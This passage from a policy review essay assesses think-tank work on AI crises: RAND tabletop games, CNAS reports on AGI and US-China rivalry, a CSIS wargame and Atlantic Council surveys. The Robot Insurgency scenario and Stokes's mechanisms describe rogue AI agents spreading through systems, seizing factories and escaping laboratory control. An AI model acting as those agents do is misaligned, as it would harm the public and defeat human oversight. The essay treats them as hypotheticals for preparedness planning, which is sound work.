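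The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Its categories, such as energy and health care, are too broad to identify which equipment to disconnect. Private companies own much of the equipment, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so a shutdown would need help from foreign firms too. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an intruder who controls the software could disable a software switch. Players in two sessions worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

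In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

All four groups now said that cooperation with China was vital. They wished Washington already had a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, because building one during a crisis would take too long. A back channel is inexpensive and doesn't rule out a military response, so it is one of the few things on their list that helps with the first turn's dilemma. The president could at least ask China whether it was under attack too. Washington might not believe the answer, but familiarity built up beforehand would probably help.

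The players also wanted to counterattack but had little idea how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help as in wartime civil defence, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, and neither group reached agreement.

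In one session, players pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications. Only one group in four raised this problem, though every group's plan depended on coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society. That is a good reason to run the same game several times.

China remained a problem even after the attacker was known. Players wanted to find out where the agents had come from, who owned them, and whether their release was an accident. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the United States would need help from the country that had caused the disaster. Players also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter that.

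The script makes the crisis easier in one respect, because players learn the truth after a week and have no reason to doubt it. A real investigation might take months and still leave room for argument. Smith and colleagues plan runs in which players can identify an attacker quickly, to find out how much that helps. It would be at least as useful to run a version in which the damage grows in the second turn and players still don't learn the truth.

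### What four sessions can show

| Players in Robot Insurgency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

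Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts. In the third run, the committee of "principals" had no current or former principals, and nine of its twelve members were junior analysts. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government. Smith and colleagues say when a point came up in all four sessions, or in one or two, but not which sessions, so readers can't tell whether the fourth group worried about different things from the others.

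The officials weren't a random sample either. RAND started with people whose offices dealt with AI, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown interest in AI policy, and people others recommended. That makes sense if the aim is to collect ideas, but a real Principals Committee would probably include people who had thought much less about AI, and they might take longer to accept that a computer program had gone rogue.

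RAND also made small changes to the script and the courses of action as it went along, to sharpen the discussion. Most game designers would do the same, but the changes make the runs harder to compare. If the last group spent longer on an issue than the first, the reason could be the participants or the new wording.

RAND analysts who had watched the sessions later reviewed the notes and decided which issues had mattered most. Someone who had only read the notes might have chosen differently.

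Even a point that came up every time may be less common than it seems. If only half of all possible groups would raise a certain worry, the chance that four groups picked at random would all raise it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. With dozens of possible worries, a few would come up every time by luck.

The script produced some of the findings. The main one is that players needed to know who had attacked them, but RAND had deliberately withheld this and invited them to discuss it. The first-turn scenario also included military options and the shutdown of digital systems, so players could be expected to discuss them. Findings that the script didn't prompt, such as the lack of any usable list of what to unplug or the warning about telecommunications, deserve more weight.

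The capability lists are hard to use for setting priorities. Smith and colleagues describe no budget, so players could ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without giving anything up. The Army's equipment list had the same weakness. A facilitator could help by giving players a fixed sum to spend before the crisis and having them play the second turn with what they bought.

Still, the games are quite good at revealing gaps. If a former deputy secretary doesn't know whom to call to stop a fleet of driverless lorries, one session is enough to show it. Some office in Washington may have a plan that nobody in the room had heard of, but that is easy to check, and a plan unknown to the people who would need it is nearly as bad as no plan. The after-action reports are most useful to officials as lists of questions to put to their own agencies.

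The games can't measure what a government would do, because the players advise an imaginary president and face no real consequences for getting it wrong. There is also no opposing team, so the script determines what China does. Girven reasonably says that the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, but he also describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. That would require a fixed script, comparable groups and some way of scoring decisions, and the Robot Insurgency runs had none of these. Smith and colleagues are more careful, and leave judgements about the best policies until they have enough runs of a scenario to look for trends.

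### Two Moonshots

The players in Robot Insurgency disagreed about a question that an investigation could in principle settle. The disagreement in Two Moonshots is harder to settle that way, because it was about what AGI would do for the country that had it.

In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the game.

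Both turns give the players unproven information about the technology. The Chinese deadline is an ambition, and the American claim comes from a company that has a reason to call its system AGI because it wants help. Players wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself and to have a framework for working with AI companies in place before the technology became more powerful.

The players then discussed what was holding the companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw ways to give the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would speed up American AI development. Whether that was wise depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, which the players couldn't check.

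Players who believed in that advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. How seriously players took the idea also affected their willingness to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players also disagreed about safety. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

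Many of these players probably already held their views before the game. Two hours of discussion gave them little new evidence about first-mover advantage or the danger from AI, so the game mostly shows which prior beliefs lead to which policies. This can help a president understand why the advisers disagree, though it doesn't help much in deciding which of them is right.

Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to have a quick way to assess whether AGI brings a lasting first-mover advantage. This seems hard to do quickly. Investigators can trace an attack through network logs, but the value of being first depends on how fast rivals catch up, what the technology can do and how well armies and companies use it. Analysts can study those questions for years and still disagree, and an assessment written in a week of crisis would mostly reflect what its writers already thought.

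### Viral Uplift and the economic games

Viral Uplift begins when someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated. The virus causes a global pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In this field, "uplift" means the extra ability that AI gives a person trying to do harm. RAND ran the game ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts, as Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026).

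The players' advice depended partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological weapons. If AI mainly helps trained biologists work faster, intelligence agencies can focus on the fairly few people and programmes that already have the skills. If it lets untrained people make a weapon, there are too many suspects to watch, and restricting the AI models looks more attractive. The players debated whether to restrict models or focus on particular threat actors. They also discussed what should trigger escalation or deterrence, and how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security.

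Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, because it also catches natural outbreaks. The stronger cyberdefences in Robot Insurgency would also be useful without an AI threat, since ordinary criminals attack power grids too. Players kept asking for things that public-health and cybersecurity officials would want anyway, which makes the advice easier to accept for someone who doubts the scenario. It also suggests that the obstacle is a lack of money or attention, which another AI game may not do much to change.

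The remaining games focus on domestic effects. Sytsma and colleagues draw on 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026, using an Economic Crisis scenario and a Business and Civil Society scenario. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could push whole categories of workers out of their jobs so quickly that existing safety nets would fail. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could "outpace every tool the government currently has to respond".

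After twenty-six games, it is very unlikely that this worry is confined to one unusual group of players, but their agreement doesn't show how many jobs would disappear or how soon. The claim about the government's tools is easier to test. Economists could compare different rates of job loss with the number of claims that unemployment offices can process in a month, starting with the spring of 2020, when tens of millions of Americans applied for benefits within weeks.

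RAND has also used games to find out what people outside government could do. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined observations from five exercises with a literature review and interviews in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*. They suggest that companies training the most capable models should keep safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and formal routes for staff to report problems upward. A small company that only uses AI could begin by making one executive responsible, listing where it uses AI and ensuring that a person can override important decisions. Investors, insurers and large customers could reward careful developers, and employers and unions could plan for retraining.

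These suggestions are less drastic than electromagnetic pulse weapons, but people can carry them out under existing law. They are also based on more than a single game. Cibralic and colleagues found support for a useful role for business and civil society in the literature, the interviews and the exercises.

### FlowGPT in three European capitals

In July 2026 RAND's European arm published the results of three exercises for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played members of their country's cabinet.

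In this crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that made it. The players knew roughly who was attacking them, but they argued about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a matter for the police. This took time they could have spent responding, and they concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and a slow rise in attacks might stay just below it for a long time, but it still gives officials a point at which they have to stop debating and act.

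Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a firm that ministers had promoted as a national asset. The government also had no independent way to test FlowGPT, so it had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account of the risks. Players proposed using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. This would work best if officials wrote the conditions into the contract before paying.

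In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government can still pressure FlowGPT's developer, but criminals no longer need FlowGPT. Plans that rely on restricting access or asking a company to add safeguards stop working, which leaves the players mainly to defend their own systems.

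The second turn is well designed and resembles assumption-based planning. The first turn lets players make a plan that relies on a company, and the second removes the company. Robot Insurgency similarly upsets the plans of players who prepared for an attack by another state.

The European officials found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. American players had had much the same problem when they looked for a list of systems to unplug. The Europeans also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They preferred to give the people most at risk specific advice, rather than issue general warnings or tell the public nothing.

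The results are better evidence of what officials think than those of most Robot Insurgency runs, because every player was a senior official. Between 45 and 60 people took part. There was only one session per country, so a difference between, say, the German and French results is weak evidence that officials in the two countries think differently.

### The companies' own exercises

AI companies, which appear in these scripts as applicants for government support or as sources of trouble, are running exercises too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in Axios in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely event is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson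 said the company holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The attack could be a RAND scenario, but according to Curi, the companies are mainly preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow, when voters looked for someone to blame and Congress tried to shut AI down. Much of the planning is educating members of Congress. Executives believe that no regulation can pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

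RAND started its games on the same theory of policymaking. If it is correct, the people who have a detailed plan ready that week will have a large say in what happens. RAND's reports list many playbooks that officials wish they had and that somebody still has to write. The companies have more money for that work than a think tank does, and they employ the engineers who understand the systems. They also have an obvious interest in who pays for the damage under those plans.

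Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Most of them went unnamed and their prediction may be wrong, but it implies a shorter deadline for officials than the 12 to 18 months RAND usually allows in its games.

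## Reasoning from causes and stages: CNAS on AI catastrophe and rivalry

CNAS authors usually start from causes. They ask what would make an AI disaster more likely, or what would let a country turn AI into power, and they reason through the steps without setting out a grid of possible futures. RAND's stories and games instead describe events, such as a Chinese crash programme or an attack by robots.

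### From catastrophes to rivalry

CNAS published *Catalyzing Crisis*, by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, in 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. Drexel and Withers thought the debate about large-scale AI risks was confused. They wanted officials, companies and journalists to distinguish existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, from catastrophic risks, which are disasters on a smaller scale. They advised national-security officials to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which they considered more likely and more urgent. That ranking is fairly safe, since smaller disasters usually happen more often than larger ones, but it doesn't determine how much effort each deserves.

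Drexel and Withers sort catastrophes by where people use AI. Their high-risk domains include biosecurity, cybersecurity, military systems and critical infrastructure, and they also want agencies to examine finance and nuclear command and control. In all of these, the danger rises when AI is put into a system whose failure could cause serious harm. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer about a valve is a nuisance, but the same model could kill people if it operated the valve in a chemical plant. In biosecurity and cybersecurity, people may also use AI to do harm deliberately, and keeping AI out of chemical plants would not prevent this.

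Sorting by domain lets an official at the Department of Energy or the Treasury see which part of the problem is theirs. It works less well for accidents that begin outside American control. Drexel and Withers therefore want the government to plan for AI catastrophes abroad and make the United States better able to withstand them.

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry*, published in April 2025, applies some of this thinking to the contest with China. Drexel argues that experts have concentrated on military and economic competition and often miss other ways the two countries' approaches to AI could change the world. He names four areas: the norms of conflict, the power of the state, bioethics and catastrophic risks. A rivalry could do great damage in any of them even if neither country wins.

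### Five ways AGI could shift power

*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report, returns to the question of who gains. Stokes has a background in Chinese foreign and military policy, and he held a White House post on then-Vice President Biden's national security staff (US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Jacob Stokes Bio*, 2024). He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and offers what he calls "informed speculation" about the consequences, drawing on the history of US-Chinese competition and on international relations.

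The main claim is that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. A government would still have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, and Stokes warns that this may sometimes fail. He says that AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. For example, if an AGI could inspect cargo as well as a customs officer but cost $200 an hour to run, while the officer cost $50, it would save money only once its cost fell below $50.

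The report names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power and suggests limits on them to make the debate more realistic.

The first is economic growth and productive capacity, where a head start may matter less than it seems. If AGI raised a country's annual growth from 2 percent to 5 percent, and its rival got the same boost six months later, the leader's economy would end up only about 1.5 percent larger than if both had started together. The gain would be much bigger if early AGI helped its owner build better AGI, attract investment and stay ahead. RAND researchers call an early lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing a "decisive economic advantage." Any gain also depends on businesses using the technology, and a CNAS commentary in The Center Square (2025) argued that talk of imminent AGI was crowding out careful plans for adoption.

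AGI could also strengthen a country's influence over the information people receive around the world. If people in Brazil or Indonesia got their news, translations and advice from a Chinese AI system, Beijing might influence what they learned about Taiwan. But other governments can block a foreign service or pay for one of their own, and people who notice a slant may stop trusting the service.

New military capabilities are the mechanism closest to the "wonder weapons" in Mitre and Predd's list of five problems. An AGI might design a better missile quickly, but the army would still need factories, explosives, test ranges and trained crews. But a new cyberweapon needs no factory, so a country could turn AGI into military power much faster through software.

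Large-scale misalignment, where AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend, or loss of control could take power away from the country that built the AGI. Either could also hurt its rival, since a system that escaped from an American laboratory could spread to other countries. Each government could therefore be harmed by the other's carelessness.

The last mechanism is political. AGI could make a country richer while putting many of its citizens out of work, and angry voters might then elect a government that restricts AI or loses interest in allies. Stokes's list allows for a country to gain through growth and lose through politics at the same time, a case that RAND's eight futures leave out.

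The list leaves out, or at least gives no separate heading to, Mitre and Predd's problem of amateurs using AI to make pathogens. Such a pathogen may do enormous harm without shifting power from Washington to Beijing. CNAS's *Red Lines*, by Daniel Remler, comes closer to addressing this danger. According to a summary in the think tank's newsletter, *Sharper* (2026), Remler wants to measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI, and thinks policymakers can respond effectively only if they stop framing the problem as a race. For example, a freely downloadable Chinese model that helps criminals attack hospitals is dangerous even if American models are far better.

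### Four stages and their choices

Stokes next divides the future into four phases, according to how close each country is to AGI.

While the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, Washington has to decide how much to invest in it. Money spent on ever-larger models can't also go toward putting existing AI to work in factories or the armed forces. The decision depends partly on whether China is making the same investment, and Stokes finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it does Silicon Valley's. Washington must also decide how much American technology to keep from China and what to discuss with Beijing. Talks are easiest at this stage, when neither side has much to give up. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks.

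Time is short when one country is on the cusp of AGI. If that country is the United States, its government has to protect the laboratories from theft and sabotage, and decide whether to delay for safety tests while a rival may be catching up. If it is China, the US government has to decide whether to interfere. Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, citing its progress in robotics. He says the US government should study a range of measures, including preventive military strikes on data centres. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy at RAND would instead make the United States resilient enough to get through the transition without attacking anyone.

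Once one country has AGI and the other doesn't, the country behind can try to copy the technology or damage it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Sabotage would probably achieve less at this stage than before AGI was built, because a trained model is a set of files and its owner can keep copies in many places. If China were ahead, bombing its data centres would reduce the number of copies it could run, but might not remove its AGI. Rivals therefore have an incentive to strike early, when the evidence is weakest. Stealing the technology is less likely to start a war, although Stokes notes that American intelligence agencies haven't been organised to gather technological secrets for decades.

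If only the United States had AGI, it would have to decide whether to share the technology with allies. Sharing it would strengthen the alliance but create more places to steal it from, while withholding it would leave the allies dependent. The United States would also have to decide how much to reassure Beijing, whose leaders would be considering the same kinds of sabotage.

Once both countries have AGI, it is too late for either to stop the other from getting it, but they can still compete over how well they use it and whose systems other countries buy. They would also need ways to tell each other about accidents, especially if an AI system did something that looked like a deliberate attack. Stokes expects the tension between rivalry and the need for coordination to last throughout, and advises policymakers to manage it because they can't resolve it.

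### If nobody sees AGI arrive

The report warns that the phases "might blur together" if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable. This is a bigger problem than its brief warning implies, because the advice depends on knowing which phase is under way.

Two officials in late 2026 could agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about where the world is in Stokes's sequence. One, using CNAS's looser definition of AGI, could reasonably argue that both countries have it, which would put the world at the end of the sequence. The other, using the stricter definition from RAND's eight futures, would place it at the beginning, with both countries still pursuing AGI. Neither would notice the two middle phases, where the decisions about sabotage and war occur. Even with an agreed definition, the phase in which only one country has AGI might last just a few months if the other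 country is that close behind.

A plan that waits for AGI to be announced would fail if people did not recognise the threshold when it was crossed. They may recognise it only long afterwards. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares early large AI models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. A CNAS commentary in The Dispatch, *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), raises a faster possibility, in which AI systems improve themselves and become superintelligent before humans realise what is happening.

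Better intelligence would help, and Stokes wants the government to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading models. But warnings about rare events are often false. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that China is on the cusp of AGI, and that American agencies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if it were and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, they would raise 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a president who ordered a strike after every alarm would be wrong more than half the time.

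In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If the danger comes from a period when nobody knows who is ahead, there is some reason to get through it quickly. But this works only if the uncertainty eventually ends. If AGI has no recognisable arrival, speeding up would only give governments less time to interpret each new model.

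The five mechanisms are much more useful than the phases if AGI arrives gradually, because officials can measure whether AI is raising productivity, improving weapons or putting people out of work without deciding whether it counts as AGI.

### Preparing before the evidence is in

Another CNAS report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers (November 2025), avoids the threshold almost entirely. It examines how the federal government can respond to dangerous AI when companies know far more about it than officials do. It reports that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing power and that private owners hold almost 94 percent of the American share. About 70 percent of the world's computing power is therefore in American private hands.

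The central problem is that officials should base rules on evidence, but the harm may happen before the evidence is complete. According to the report, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes, which means task length doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, if officials took 18 months to write a rule, models would by then be able to do tasks about eight times as long as when drafting began.

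Egan and colleagues recommend that the government build three capacities:

- Situational awareness, so that officials notice new abilities and risks. The report would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, the lead agency for AI risks, and give whistleblowers at AI companies more protection. Officials would also plan how to make companies share information if voluntary arrangements fail.
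- Policy agility, so that the government can change its rules quickly. Agencies would write contingency plans for particular risk scenarios, and a new interagency working group would report regularly to Congress.
- Incident response, so that agencies and companies can contain the damage together. They would hold regular tabletop exercises, update existing cybersecurity playbooks and review each incident afterwards.

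The contingency plans are the most useful answer to the conflict between waiting for evidence and acting quickly. Officials can debate a rule while the danger is still hypothetical, agree on what evidence would justify it, and bring it into force only if that evidence appears. They still have to guess which dangers to plan for, but a wrong guess wastes some staff time without restricting industry.

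The report also includes an argument aimed at an administration that dislikes regulation. It says that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear energy back for decades, and that an AI disaster could provoke a similar backlash. Someone who cares only about American technological leadership would therefore have a reason to pay for safety.

### What an official can do with causes

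Suppose an official must advise on selling advanced AI chips to China. President Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and CNAS's Janet Egan and James Sanders have written that this threatens a key American advantage. Stokes's mechanisms divide the decision into questions that different experts can answer. An economist can estimate how much the chips would raise Chinese productivity, and a military analyst can consider which weapons programmes lack computing power. If one estimate proves wrong, the official knows which part of the advice to change.

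The eight stories by Pavel and colleagues are worse for this because they differ in so many ways, but they are better at showing how causes combine. An official who reads The New '90s beside Mushroom Cloud Computing can see that a chip ban might both reduce China's capabilities and give it more reason to fight, a combination that someone working down a list could easily miss.

A causal account cannot cover every combination. If each of the five mechanisms could favour either country, there would be 32 combinations in every phase and 128 across all four. The mechanisms also have no common unit, so if AGI adds 10 percent to American output but causes a constitutional crisis, the framework provides no way to judge whether the United States has become stronger.

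### Speculation without a test

The limits Stokes sets make the analysis more sensible but also hard to prove wrong. If AGI transforms the American economy, that fits the growth mechanism, and if it doesn't, that fits Stokes's warning that the conversion might fail. The report would be easier to test if it tied each mechanism to an observable result, such as a rise in productivity within three years of AI reaching a given level of performance.

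One of the riskier judgements is Stokes's view, as reported by Wilkins, that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". There is some precedent for this, since Iran didn't go to war after the Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. But China has far more means of retaliating. Washington would also risk sabotage only if it believed AGI was enormously valuable, and Beijing would probably believe the same about the system it had just lost, which makes restraint less likely.

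A game could test this a little further if specialists on Chinese decision-making played Beijing and were free to choose their response. RAND's scripted games don't allow that, but they provide a smaller check by exposing assumptions that a single author would have to notice alone. In Two Moonshots, for example, Predd and colleagues saw players' advice change with their definition of AGI. Stokes recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese AGI, and its results could show which parts of the speculation other experts reject.

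In September 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) covered the report under a headline that translates as *"Reckless in the extreme": US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres*. The article said that the report used a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. Stokes had asked officials only to study and rehearse such measures, but a Chinese planner might not rely on the distinction between that and proposing an attack. Iran had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March, so the threat was no longer hypothetical. China could respond by spreading its computing across more sites or hiding its best models, which would make it even harder for American agencies to tell which phase they were in.

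## AI inside general foresight: CSIS games and Atlantic Council surveys

CSIS has run an experiment on how uncertainty about a rival's military reliance on AI affects officials' choices in a future crisis. The AI in the experiment is machine learning that helps commanders and analysts, far short of AGI. The Atlantic Council's yearly surveys also treat AI as one influence among many, alongside trade, alliances and the climate. Stokes at CNAS, by contrast, assumes AGI from the start.

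### Green State against Purple State

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) reports on two tabletop exercises that the think tank's Futures Lab ran in early 2023. All 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players' opinions of China or the United States would influence their choices less.

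The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green State's aims, but different intelligence estimates of Purple State's AI. One group learned how much AI Purple used and that it roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple used AI, but not how deeply it had built AI into its decisions. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent each round, whatever the players did. RAND's crisis games also use scripts, but CSIS varied only one fact between the groups so it could compare them.

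In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, and the dead included four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck across the region, destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, players picked a military response and said which part of Purple's "battle network" to target: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

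The two groups began in much the same way. In each, more than 60 percent of players combined different kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military measures alone. The overall severity of their choices didn't differ significantly. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level more often, ten times to the other group's four, because they expected Purple's systems to detect a faint signal. Players who didn't know about it chose level 3 more often, 23 times to 14, to test what Purple could do.

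Once fighting began, the informed players tended to target Purple's decision-making and data processing, hoping to slow the war and give people time to think. They were warier of hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. The uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, such as missile launchers, because they understood what those did. Some also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice. These differences in targets were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in how likely players thought nuclear escalation was.

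The only significant difference came in the third round. Informed players chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Uninformed players chose a heavier conventional attack, hoping to shock Purple into stopping, a strategy they called "escalating to de-escalate".

### How far the experiment goes

Because CSIS used random assignment, it can make a stronger causal claim than RAND can in Robot Insurgency, where both the players and the script changed between runs. If the uninformed group attacked harder, its lack of knowledge about Purple's AI may well be the reason.

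CSIS also says that its results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support this, because both groups faced a rival that used AI. Testing the claim would require a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS proposes adding in future. Another useful group would know about Purple's AI but not, say, the size of its missile force. Officials might respond more forcefully to any large gap in their intelligence, in which case the result has little to do with AI.

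Only one of the six statistical comparisons CSIS reports between the groups was significant. If CSIS used the usual 5 percent threshold and knowing about Purple's AI made no difference, six independent tests would still have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^6).

The findings of "no difference" are just as unreliable. Even if knowing about Purple's AI cut the share of players choosing a forceful response from 70 percent to 30 percent, a test with 14 or 15 players per group would miss the effect about half the time. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group.

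If the third-round result held up with a few hundred players, it would suggest that a country could provoke a heavier attack by hiding its AI. But openness is also risky, since the informed players used what they knew to target Purple's decision-making. CSIS wants American and Chinese officials to discuss automation and escalation before a crisis over Taiwan, and suggests arms control that covers attacks on the systems rivals use to process information and make decisions. Such an agreement would make openness less dangerous if each side believed the other would keep to it in a war.

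The game has little bearing on the more dramatic claims about superintelligence. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites as an example of hype the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could open the way to a disarming preventive strike. CSIS gave both countries a second-strike capability, meaning each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and nothing about Purple's AI threatened Green's ability to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries confident in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, Green and Purple are a fairly easy case, and a game in which AI could find hidden submarines might go very differently.

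### What the Atlantic Council's respondents expect

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) includes the Council's fourth annual survey of strategists and foresight specialists, drawn from its own network. Of the 447 respondents, 231 were US citizens. More than a fifth came from Europe and just under a fifth from the Global South, and over half of the Global South group came from Latin America and the Caribbean. About three-quarters of respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50. Seventy percent predicted that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, but only one respondent was a Chinese citizen.

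*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58 percent of survey respondents expected AGI by 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task", which is about as strict as the definition behind RAND's eight futures. Felton's article *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* reports that 73 percent expected AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield without a human. Forty-seven percent of respondents expected the United States to lead in technological innovation, and 44 percent expected China to lead.

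The previous edition had no finding about AI among its main ten, as Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2025) list them in *Welcome to 2035*, though it did ask about AI's overall effect. Some of the answers can be set side by side:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 15 November to 2 December 2024 | 14 November to 5 December 2025 |
| Respondents | 357 | 447 |
| US citizens | 195 | 231 |
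| Expect AI to affect the world positively over ten years | 58% | 56% |
| Expect AI to affect it negatively | 29% | 32% |
| Name job losses and disruption from technology as the biggest threat to prosperity | 6% | 14% |

Aylward and colleagues highlight the three-point rise in negative views, but that is too small to mean much. Even with two random samples of this size, chance could easily produce a six-point gap. The rise in worry about jobs is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it, but it could reflect a change in who answered, since the Council didn't question the same people both times.

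Felton objects that the respondents are a self-selecting group and that the results lean towards the views of American men. A larger sample from the same network wouldn't fix this. The respondents may also lack expertise on particular questions. In the 2026 edition, 58 percent expected China to be the leading economic power within a decade. The Council's own economics specialists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, replied that this was "very likely wrong", and calculated that at 2025 growth rates China's economy would overtake America's in 2041. The same share of respondents expected AGI, and most people who study strategy have no more specialist knowledge of AI than of Chinese growth.

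The Council's technology staff don't agree about AGI either. Graham Brookie, who oversees its technology programmes, thinks AGI is highly likely within ten years. Tess deBlanc-Knowles doubts that training models on ever more data will necessarily produce it. Emerson Brooking expects progress to soon reach what feels like a ceiling.

The 58 percent is best read as a measure of opinion in Washington and its foreign policy network abroad. A decade ago, a strategist who planned for AGI might have seemed eccentric, but now most people in this network expect it. That may affect policy whether or not they are right, since officials tend to take an idea more seriously when their colleagues believe it.

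### Three futures without AGI

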